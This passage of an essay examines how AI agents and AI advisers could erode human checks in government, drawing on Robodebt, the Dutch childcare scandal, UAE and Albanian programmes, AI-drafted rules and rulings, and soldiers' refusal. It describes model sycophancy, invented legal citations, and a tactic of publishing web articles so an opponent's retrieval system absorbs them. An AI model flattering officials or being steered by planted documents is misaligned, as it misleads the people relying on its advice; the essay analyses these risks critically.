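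Human officials chose this method and then hid its legal problems. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the law, which based benefits on actual income each fortnight. The proposal sent to cabinet ministers in March 2015 left averaging out and said that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they prepared the proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman reported in April that year that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years.

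Frontline staff noticed the errors. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* include the account of a benefits worker who went to a journalist in January 2017 and said that officers could not check the system's results against evidence that claimants or employers had already supplied. Alan Tudge, the responsible minister, dictated comments for the journalist within 15 minutes of learning of the story, but none of them addressed incorrect debts. Johnson (2023) reported on anonymous submissions from staff who said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal.

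Appeals also failed to stop the scheme, even when claimants won. Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the department corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm sent the government draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and officials left it as a draft. Two court cases in 2019 forced the government to ask the Solicitor-General, who advised that September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November 2019, after the scheme had run for about four years, the responsible minister announced that averaging alone would no longer produce debts.

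*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, estimated that the government had raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The commission found that the government had refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and written off $1.751 billion in debts. It also knew of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

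The automated steps were simple. They matched two sets of records, divided a sum by a number of fortnights, and sent out demands. But they let a few senior officials apply an unlawful method on a scale that caseworkers could not have reached. The savings in staff did not last, because the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

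In the Netherlands, officials and judges did more of the harm directly. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs (NL Times, 2020). It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid, often the whole allowance over a small fault. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

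A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. According to Courthouse News, the committee found that even "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation, and that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It partly blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges, according to Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned the following month.

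A second inquiry concluded in February 2024 that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights". Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reported that tens of thousands of parents had been accused of fraud. Redress was slow. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) described one couple, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, who had testified to the inquiry and were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

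The Dutch tax authority used software to help choose whom to suspect. Its risk system used dual nationality to classify people automatically, according to a case summary by Enforcement Tracker, and the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of the data. Staff were also told to use prejudiced criteria. In a separate case about a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that an internal investigation had found instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk. People also decided to treat a mistake on a form as fraud and to penalize it severely.

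The two scandals weaken a common argument for human staff, which is that they will stop an injustice. Thousands of people worked on these programmes and many of them saw what was happening, yet both programmes ran for years. Neither government used AI agents, so neither scandal is direct evidence about them.

### AI agents handle the claim

AI agents would probably treat Ana better than Robodebt would have. One agent could read her whole file, see that the job ended in June, write to the restaurant, and request her bank statements. Another could decide the claim and explain the decision in her language. Robodebt replaced inquiries with averaging because inquiries by people were expensive. If an inquiry by an AI agent costs a few cents, an agency can afford one in every case and may make fewer mistakes than it did with caseworkers.

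AI agents could also take over official decisions that fixed rules could not automate. Bovens and Zouridis observed that software suits laws with an if/then structure, and fits badly where a law only lists the interests that an official must weigh. An agent that works with ordinary language can be told to weigh the needs of a child against those of a parent, and will produce a reasoned answer, though its quality is harder to check than a tax calculation. Still, being hard to program no longer protects social work, planning and immigration cases from automation.

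What Ana loses is contact with people who could act on her behalf or against their superiors.

| | Caseworkers decide | Fixed rules decide | AI agents decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticing an error** | The caseworker, while reading the file | A designer, or a clerk after an objection | An auditor, if one happens to pick the file |
| **Bending a rule** | The caseworker, for one person | A designer, for everyone at once | Whoever writes the agents' instructions |
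| **Refusing an order** | Any of thousands of staff | Designers and the remaining clerks | The few people who run the agents |
| **Leaking** | Anyone who has received the order | Staff who know the rules or read the complaints | People with access to the instructions and logs |

An appeal may not help much if another agent hears it. Two agents built on the same model, with the same instructions, are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second caseworker, with different training and habits, may catch what the first missed. An agency could use a different model for appeals or guarantee a human hearing, but both cost money, and a manager who sees the agents agree in 98 per cent of appeals will wonder whether the expense is justified. Ana may also never appeal, because an agent can write a clear and courteous letter in support of a wrong decision. Robodebt's notices at least made people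 suspicious, because they did not explain how the department had calculated a debt.

Agents would make leniency easier to withdraw. A government that wants caseworkers to be harsher has to retrain them, watch them and put up with some who quietly carry on as before. With agents, it could make the whole office harsher overnight by changing one line of instructions. It could make the office kinder just as quickly, which would help when a flood or a factory closure leaves thousands of people in need at once.

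### How far governments have gone

The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would transform 50 per cent of government sectors, services and processes within two years. On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the change and FedAI, a shared platform that gives government bodies access to AI models and tools (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026).

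*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets. The government wants to train 80,000 federal employees, at least halve the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies, and run at least 90 per cent of its agent systems on secure government infrastructure. It also wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 per cent. The accuracy target makes most sense as a 90 per cent cut in errors, because an office that already gets 95 per cent of decisions right cannot become 90 per cent more accurate. Such a cut would reduce that office's mistakes from one in 20 decisions to one in 200.

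On 27 November the government announced FedAI's first 17 partners, which include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local company Arabic.AI (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud are also among the nine companies that will help train the federal workforce (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*), so some of the firms that supply the platform will also teach officials how to use it.

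Most of the programme was still a plan at the end of November 2026. The government had chosen partners, approved a strategy and, in August, held a workshop for more than 100 officials. Its assistant for the public, Mira, is due in March 2027. Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that the Cabinet had approved Mira as the only platform for government services. If so, it matters what happens to people whom Mira fails to understand. Neither Gokulan nor Ata names a service in which agents already decide cases.

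The 50 per cent target is also vague. ANI (2026) reports in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* that the aim is to convert half of all operations, services and tasks into models "driven" by AI agents, while Ata writes of models "supported" by them. An agent that drafts a letter for an official to correct would count as support, but letting an agent settle a claim alone would be a much larger change. The programme's motto is "human leads, AI enables", and the plan to train 80,000 employees suggests that the government expects to keep many of them for now. But the August workshop launched a part of the programme that covers strategy, foresight and policy, so the government's plans extend beyond clerical work.

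Published figures from democracies mostly count AI projects. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 per cent had deployed some form of AI. Both figures predate the common use of AI agents, so they serve more as a baseline than as a description of late 2026. They also count a translation tool the same as a system that selects people for investigation, and they do not show how many decisions a person still reads.

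### What refusal and leaks are worth

A rough calculation shows why the number of staff matters. Suppose each official who learns of an unlawful instruction has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* officials does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

The figure is about 95 per cent with 300 officials and about 5 per cent with the five people who might run a set of agents. Real officials do not decide independently, since they watch their colleagues and fear the same managers. A ruler could also pick five engineers for their loyalty far more easily than 300 clerks.

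Robodebt shows the limits of this protection. Somebody exposed the scheme early in 2017, but it went on for almost three more years. Officials had doubts from the start, and some who spoke up felt silenced and left the public service (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Australia's Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total (Wong, 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*). Most caseworkers probably never consider defying an order, because they have mortgages, they trust the legal department, and each sees only a small part of the programme.

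Yet people inside the departments supplied much of the information that outsiders later used. Lawyers had put their warning in writing in 2014. The benefits worker's account reached the press, and staff told the royal commission, which heard 115 witnesses, about the pressure they were under. A leak rarely stops a government on its own, but it gives journalists, opposition politicians and courts evidence they can use. A refusal can have a more immediate effect in the armed forces, for example when soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd.

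Good records could replace some of what is lost. Agents can log every step, and those logs don't depend on an official's memory or willingness to risk their job. An agency could also instruct its agents to reject unlawful orders and report them to an outside body, which they might do more reliably than frightened officials. Both measures depend on who controls the system. The senior officials who kept any mention of averaging out of a cabinet proposal would not have wanted agents that reported the omission, and they would have had a say in the agents' instructions.

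The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Governments could apply both ideas to agents, although publishing an agent's instructions reveals less about its behaviour than publishing a fixed formula does. The commission also recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when an agency designs a new programme, but an agency that has replaced its caseworkers with agents will have few frontline staff left to consult.

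## How decisions could pass from leaders, legislators and judges to the systems that advise them

Ministers, legislators and judges mostly base their decisions on papers that others prepare, and AI systems now prepare some of those papers. This could lead to leaders signing decisions that they no longer shape.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that something similar happened to Chinese emperors. An emperor had the right to decide everything, but he couldn't see conditions across a huge territory or read every report, so he depended on intermediaries. According to Niu, these intermediaries never took the throne, but they gained control over what people dared to report, which papers reached the emperor, and the first draft of his reply. Each kind of control has a counterpart in AI systems that advise governments.

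### What people dare to report

Zhao Gao, chancellor under the Qin dynasty in the third century BCE, wanted to know whether the court would obey him if he rebelled. According to the historian Sima Qian, he presented a deer to the Second Emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked whether the chancellor was mistaken. Some officials kept silent, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and the rest were terrified of him. Honesty had become too dangerous, so the emperor could no longer rely on what his officials told him.

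The AI counterpart Niu identifies is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Developers train many models partly on human ratings. People compare answers, a second model learns which answers they prefer, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters like confident answers that match their own views, the main model learns to give those. Niu cites research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that models often agreed with users' mistaken opinions. A minister who asks why her housing plan will work may get a list of reasons and no warning about its flaws.

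The comparison with Zhao Gao is loose. The emperor could see that the animal was a deer, and a sycophantic model would have agreed with him. Zhao Gao's closest counterpart is the company that sets the model's training goals, which usually has no wish to deceive a minister. A minister advised by a flattering model also still acts on her own opinions, so she loses warnings more than she loses control over decisions.

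### Which papers arrive

After the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, the Tang emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others, and in time those serving as commissioners for privy affairs had more power than the chancellor. They rarely needed to forge anything, because they could influence decisions by controlling the order in which the emperor received reports. In Niu's example, if a report of a famine arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign, the famine plays no part in his decision.

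Many office AI systems choose papers through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and then writes an answer from what it finds. An embedding model turns the question and each document into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system then calculates how close each document's vector *d* is to the question's vector *q*, often with the cosine of the angle between them:

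$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The language model receives only the few documents with the highest scores. If a ministry holds 4,000 papers on transport and the system retrieves ten, the model writes its summary without the other 3,990. Most of those are irrelevant, but the best argument against a fuel tax may be in a district office's letter about bus drivers leaving their jobs, and that letter may rank eleventh because most of it is about staffing. The summary would then omit the letter, and the minister would not know to ask for it.

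Outsiders can take advantage of this. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, describes how a lawyer could publish views that fill a gap in the debate on a question, expecting the other side's AI to find and absorb them. In his French example, it is unclear whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council should review a budget the government adopts by ordinance, and lawyers have debated this largely in specialist journals. A single article on the open web could then carry more weight with an AI system than with a reader of those journals.

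Private secretaries also choose which papers go into a minister's box, and they rarely keep a list of what they left out. An AI system could keep that list automatically. But if every ministry uses the same search system, it may leave out the same kinds of paper in all of them.

### Who writes the first draft

The first Ming emperor, Hongwu, abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself. This left the emperor with more paperwork than one person could handle. Grand secretaries took over the reading and attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. According to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". He could approve a reply with a stroke of vermilion ink, but to reject it he had to study the case and write his own.

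Language models now write such drafts, and Niu adds that their fluency makes mistakes harder to see, because readers take good grammar and a confident tone as signs of accuracy. Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He could have caught the error only by looking up each case, as the airline's lawyers did. They couldn't find the cases and told the judge, who fined him. A minister often has no opponent to check a file this way before she signs it.

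A draft can also narrow a decision without containing any mistake. If four options are lawful and the draft presents only one, a minister who checks every fact will find nothing wrong and may never learn about the other three. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used the term "second face of power" for this ability to keep choices from being considered.

### Why a sensible leader signs unread

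These kinds of control matter because of the verification gap, the difference between what a decision-maker formally approves and what that person can afford to check. Suppose a minister's office receives 200 AI drafts a day. Checking a draft costs 40, an unchecked draft is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and an error costs 1,000. The expected loss from signing a draft unread is

$$0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$$

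which is half the cost of checking it. The office therefore does better to sign everything, and about four errors a day get through. They cost 4,000, while checking all 200 drafts would cost 8,000. If the 40 stands for minutes of work, one official could check 12 drafts in an eight-hour day, so the verification gap would be 188 drafts.

With these costs, signing unread pays whenever the error rate is below 4 per cent. This has an odd consequence when the system improves:

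| Error rate | Expected loss per unread draft | What the office does | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Checks every draft | 0 |
| 3% | 30 | Signs unread | 6 |
| 2% | 20 | Signs unread | 4 |
| 0.5% | 5 | Signs unread | 1 |

When the system's error rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent, the office stops checking, and the errors that reach the public rise from none to six a day. The total cost falls from 8,000 to 6,000, so the office has acted sensibly. But the burden has shifted from its staff, who spent time checking, to the six people outside the office whom the errors affect each day.

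The example assumes that checks catch every error and that all errors do equal harm. In practice a leader would read a draft about troop movements and approve one about a school visit without reading it. That works as long as somebody other than the drafting system sorts the important papers from the routine ones. It works less well if somebody wants to hide something from the leader, because that person will put it among the papers that nobody reads.

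Blame can make officials even less willing to disagree. Niu argues that an official who overrides the system and gets it wrong takes full responsibility, while one who follows it can point to its good record. Suppose a wrong override costs the official 500 and a wrong approval costs only 50. If the official thinks the system is wrong with probability *w*, overriding is better only if

$$500(1-w) < 50w$$

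so the official must be about 91 per cent sure. With equal penalties, 50 per cent would be enough. Niu also borrows Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the human nearest to a machine absorbs the blame when it fails. The two arguments pull against each other, because someone who expects to take the blame for the machine's errors has a good reason to check its work.

### Whether people correct a machine's advice

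Automation bias is psychologists' term for following automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Niu relies mainly on older research, such as a 1999 study in which Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people simulated flight tasks and an imperfect automated aid. Participants often followed the aid's wrong instructions even when other instruments contradicted them.

Later experiments more closely resemble the work of courts and professionals. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, especially when they saw it before making up their own minds. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, advice from a language model on written cases. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half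 the cases scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for those given error-free advice.

In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, however, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. So people often fail to correct bad advice, but they may not trust machines more than they trust other advisers. Niu's argument doesn't depend on that extra trust, because AI systems gain influence as they supply more of the advice, even if officials give it only as much weight as a colleague's.

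None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how officials would behave after years of using a system. They might learn where it tends to go wrong, or they might stop checking because it rarely makes mistakes. Agudo's result suggests that a judge should write down a provisional view before opening the AI's draft, though that would take up much of the time the draft was meant to save.

### Fewer recorded failures in more digital states

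Leaders who don't check drafts may still learn about errors from complaints and newspapers. Niu tested whether this becomes less likely as governments go digital, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of public reports of AI failures, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. The predictor was the country's score the year before on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates digital public services from 0 to 1. The model compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend. The one-year delay leaves 80 observations.

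More digital services were associated with a lower chance of any recorded failure. The coefficient was -1.004 (standard error 0.498), so a rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that chance. Niu found no clear effect on the number of failures per million people (-0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu interprets the lower chance as a sign that digital administrations absorb problems internally, so fewer of them become public.

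This is weak evidence. The main estimate is only about twice its standard error and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. With ten countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly -2.1 to 0.1, which includes no effect. The UN publishes the index every two years, so the 80 observations contain only about 40 separate readings. A second version of the model gives a result significant at the 5 per cent level, but it uses only six countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never. Niu also describes the incident-rate estimate as covering only cases where an incident was recorded, but it uses all 80 observations, including years without incidents.

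The database is also a problem because it includes failures by private companies, such as a driverless car hitting someone, which have little to do with a government's online tax forms. Niu reasonably calls the study a "plausibility probe".

Even a much larger study of this kind could not settle the question, because a safer administration would produce the same result. Suppose one ministry makes two serious errors a year and both reach the newspapers, while another makes 20 and hides 18 of them. Both would have two recorded failures, and an auditor would have to open files at random to tell them apart. Niu accepts this, and points to Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal as harm that grew for years in highly digital states. Those cases show that a state with few reported failures can be hiding serious ones, but they don't show how often this happens.

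### Drafting laws and regulations

Several governments have started using AI to draft rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write federal regulations. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. He entered a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, although it seemed to lack the text that would become law. The department's general counsel later said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and added, "We want good enough." One employee took the plan to mean that staff would proofread what the machine wrote. Another said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was not yet published.

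The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people who could find a mistake. After an agency drafts a federal rule, a White House office still reviews it, the public can comment, and a court can strike it down if the agency did not reason properly. But federal agencies also use AI to sort public comments, so an agency could have one system write a rule and another group the objections to it.

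Congressional staff use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. Congressional lawyers say these bills take longer to fix than to draft (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). Using AI therefore saves the staff time but adds to the lawyers' work. When checking takes longer than writing, an office with a backlog must rewrite bills from scratch or let some errors through.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further in its plans. In April 2025 it announced that AI would help write new laws and revise existing ones, and it created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). In January 2026 the government followed with a white paper written with the consultancy PwC and Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Its central proposal, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem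 whitepaper*, is a live digital model of the country's laws that would monitor their effects, propose amendments and simulate the results. The government expects the system to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent.

The white paper calls AI an assistant and has humans make the decisions at every critical point. Pinsent Masons reported that it also puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of speed. But the proposed model would combine all three controls Niu describes. It would report how a law is working, select the evidence and draft the amendment. It would also predict whether the amendment will succeed. An official who doubted a proposal would need information from outside the system to argue against it.

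In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), Mauro Zamboni of Stockholm University proposes limiting AI's role by separating the gathering, analysis and communication of knowledge from legislative judgment, which he reserves for democratically authorised institutions. This would rule out a machine that votes, but a legislature could follow the distinction exactly and still approve whatever its analysts sent. Niu's history suggests that the separation is hard to maintain, because the eunuchs and secretaries gained their power by handling information.

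Parliaments have so far relied mostly on personal responsibility. Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, told members that AI may help draft amendments but that they remain responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). But a member can accept responsibility for a text without having read it, and voters may not know who or what wrote it. One study found that politicians were using AI to write speeches and laws without disclosing it (Euronews, 2026, *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters*). Irish departments have a stricter rule, under which civil servants may use certain AI tools but not to generate answers to parliamentary questions (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). This protects one of the few occasions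 when a government has to explain itself to its critics.

### Judges who sign drafts

Judges have already issued AI-drafted text without checking it properly. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Wingate's order, which had paused a state law on diversity programmes in schools, named people who were not parties to the case. In letters made public that October, the judges said an intern had used ChatGPT for one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

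A Georgia divorce case shows the same weakness in a court that may not have used AI itself. The trial judge signed an order that one side's lawyer had prepared, as American judges often do. The order's reasoning, which came from the lawyer and possibly a chatbot, relied on cases that did not exist. An appeals court cancelled the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer, whose filings it suspected contained material invented by AI.

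In all three cases, lawyers on the losing side had a strong reason to read the ruling closely, and the courts then corrected it. This makes courts safer than most ministries. The protection is weaker where one side has no lawyer, which is common in cases about debt, eviction and immigration. It would also weaken if both sides and the judge checked citations with the same AI tool. Specialist tools do not yet fully solve the problem. Niu cites a 2024 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading AI products for legal research invented or misstated material in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but this also gives people less reason to look for them, as in the minister's office.

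### Law that people cannot read without AI

AI drafting could eventually make the law too large for people to check. Long laws take a lot of work today because people have to write them, and judges, officials and lawyers have to read them. If AI reduces the work of both writing and reading, a ministry can add a special rule for every unusual case without making more work for anyone in government. Legislators who want to change the law then have to ask an AI system what the current law is, a dependence Kulveit and colleagues also expect, and they need another AI system to check the answer.

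Length alone already makes regulations hard to use. The US Code of Federal Regulations has more than 180,000 pages. Someone reading 40 pages an hour, eight hours a day, would need over two years of working days to finish it, and it would have changed in the meantime. Most citizens needed help to use it long before language models existed. But they can hire a lawyer, and lawyers as a group can read all of it because each specialises in a part. If the argument is correct, even specialists would lose this ability.

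If they did, people would find it harder to use the explicit channels of influence. To sue a ministry, a citizen needs to know which rule it broke, and to campaign against a law, voters need to know what it does. They could ask an AI system, and many would probably understand their rights better than they do now, but they would then depend on whoever controls that system, which might be the ministry.

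No country has reached this point, and AI might have the opposite effect. If legislators ask, the same tools can find contradictions, merge overlapping rules and rewrite old statutes in plain language. Researchers could track the trend directly by asking experienced lawyers the same questions about new legislation each year, without AI, and recording how many they can answer and how long they take.

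Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, makes the related claim that autonomous AI is moving beyond the law's reach altogether. He argues that the actions of such systems are neither legal nor illegal, because an AI system is not a legal person and sanctions do not deter it. However, courts can hold the operator responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Veitch's argument is stronger for systems that no identifiable person or company runs.

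### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has made the most public claim to have handed decisions to a machine. In January 2025 it launched Diella, a chatbot that helps people use the e-Albania services website. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his cabinet who would make public procurement "100% incorruptible". He said decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella", as quoted in IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

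Diella had no legal power to decide anything. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons and that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, concluded that Diella was "not really part of the government". When a video of the avatar addressed parliament on 18 September, opposition members protested and walked out. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions, and an IT expert called it "just a chatbot".

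Albania's virtual minister was still a chatbot in February 2026, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). By then the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for a million euros. She said she had agreed to lend her face and voice to a website assistant for one year, and that she learned from television that they were being used for the minister.

In December 2025 a court placed senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders. Prosecutors accuse them of favouring a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop his appeals against AKSHI tenders. Authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.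 IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the director and deputy director faced charges but that prosecutors had indicted nobody. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) says that on 26 August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as central to the scheme. The agency's former director reported to prosecutors on 12 October.

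Procurement itself had not yet changed. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to bring AI into the process by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Two months later Rama presented a new central purchasing system. In its summary, published in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government promised that technology would support every stage while decision-making would "remain human". This promise reverses what Rama said when he introduced Diella.

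In the same speech, however, Rama said that Diella would supervise technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. Diella would also assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers. The official who makes the final decision would therefore receive a file, a specification and an assessment that the system had prepared or supervised. The specification can decide the result. If it requires ten years' experience with a particular kind of software and only one company has it, that company will win even if the official chooses freely. Prosecutors suspect that somebody wrote tender criteria at AKSHI to suit certain companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

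A trustworthy and well-tested system could make such favouritism harder by comparing every specification with thousands of others and flagging those that only one bidder can meet. But the government has not published Diella's training data or code, or said in detail how the system would oversee tenders. Albania had also greatly reduced direct awards without Diella. By the government's figures, contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in 2025, while people were still writing the specifications.

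## How armies and police could stop depending on human obedience

A minister's order to clear a public square has no effect until soldiers or police carry it out. This limits rulers, because armed forces can overthrow a government or refuse to defend it against others who are trying to remove it. Neither is rare. Global datasets list 474 coup attempts and 474 mutinies between 1946 and 2018, although soldiers often mutiny over pay or conditions. Chin, Song and Wright point out in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* that close supporters, rather than civilian protesters, topple most of the dictators who fall.

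On the morning of 25 April 1974, junior officers who wanted to end Portugal's colonial wars sent armoured columns into Lisbon. A brigadier loyal to the regime ordered a tank crew to fire on one of the rebel captains, but the gunner, a corporal named José Alves Costa, shut himself inside the tank and did not fire. The dictatorship, which had lasted 48 years, fell that day.

### How refusal spreads

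Soldiers watch one another before they disobey. According to the history website Brewminate, an officer who learns that colleagues share his doubts begins to wonder whether they will follow orders, and then whether he has to. This process often starts when a crowd is too large to disperse without mass killing, but rarely during small demonstrations.

Sudan went through each stage in 2019. Scattered protesters had defied the security forces for more than three months without causing large-scale defections. On 6 April they began a sit-in outside the military's headquarters, and the next day soldiers protected them from loyalist militias. Within a week the generals had removed President Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for 30 years. But the generals then found men who would shoot the protesters. On 3 June a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, attacked the sit-in and killed more than 100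 people.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the source of the best-known statistics on mass protest. It compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to change a regime, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and visibly contributed to the result.

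Stephan and Chenoweth argue that soldiers are more likely to change sides when the people in front of them are unarmed, because shooting them is harder to justify morally and politically, and joining them is less risky. Soldiers under attack stick together. Movements can also set out to persuade police and soldiers to disobey, which Nennstiel (2025) treats as a method of resistance in its own right. If machines replaced the police and soldiers, a crowd would have nobody on the spot to persuade.

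The percentages probably overstate how often protest succeeds, because the dataset leaves out movements that police crushed before anyone noticed them. Researchers also disagree about whether nonviolence itself wins soldiers over. Movements that stay peaceful may also be larger and better organised, and the few direct tests have given mixed results. There is less doubt that the army's choice matters. Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and Tanja Eschenauer surveyed forty mass uprisings against dictators between 1946 and 2014, and they call the military "the ultimate arbiter of regime survival".

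### How many people an order needs

Suppose an order to disperse a crowd needs 20 units, and each obeys with probability 0.95. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If machines that always obey replace 18 of the units, only two can refuse, and the chance rises to

$$0.95^{2} \approx 0.90$$

A ruler with troops to spare is much safer than the first figure suggests. If any 18 of the 20 units are enough, an all-human force succeeds about 92 per cent of the time. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into Beijing against the student protesters. His superiors arrested him, other officers took his troops in, and the army killed hundreds of civilians, possibly thousands.

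Units don't decide independently, either. On most days nearly everyone obeys, and on a few days many refuse together. Suppose that nine occasions out of ten are ordinary, and each unit then obeys with probability 0.99. On the tenth occasion a huge crowd has gathered, and the probability drops to 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the results are very different:

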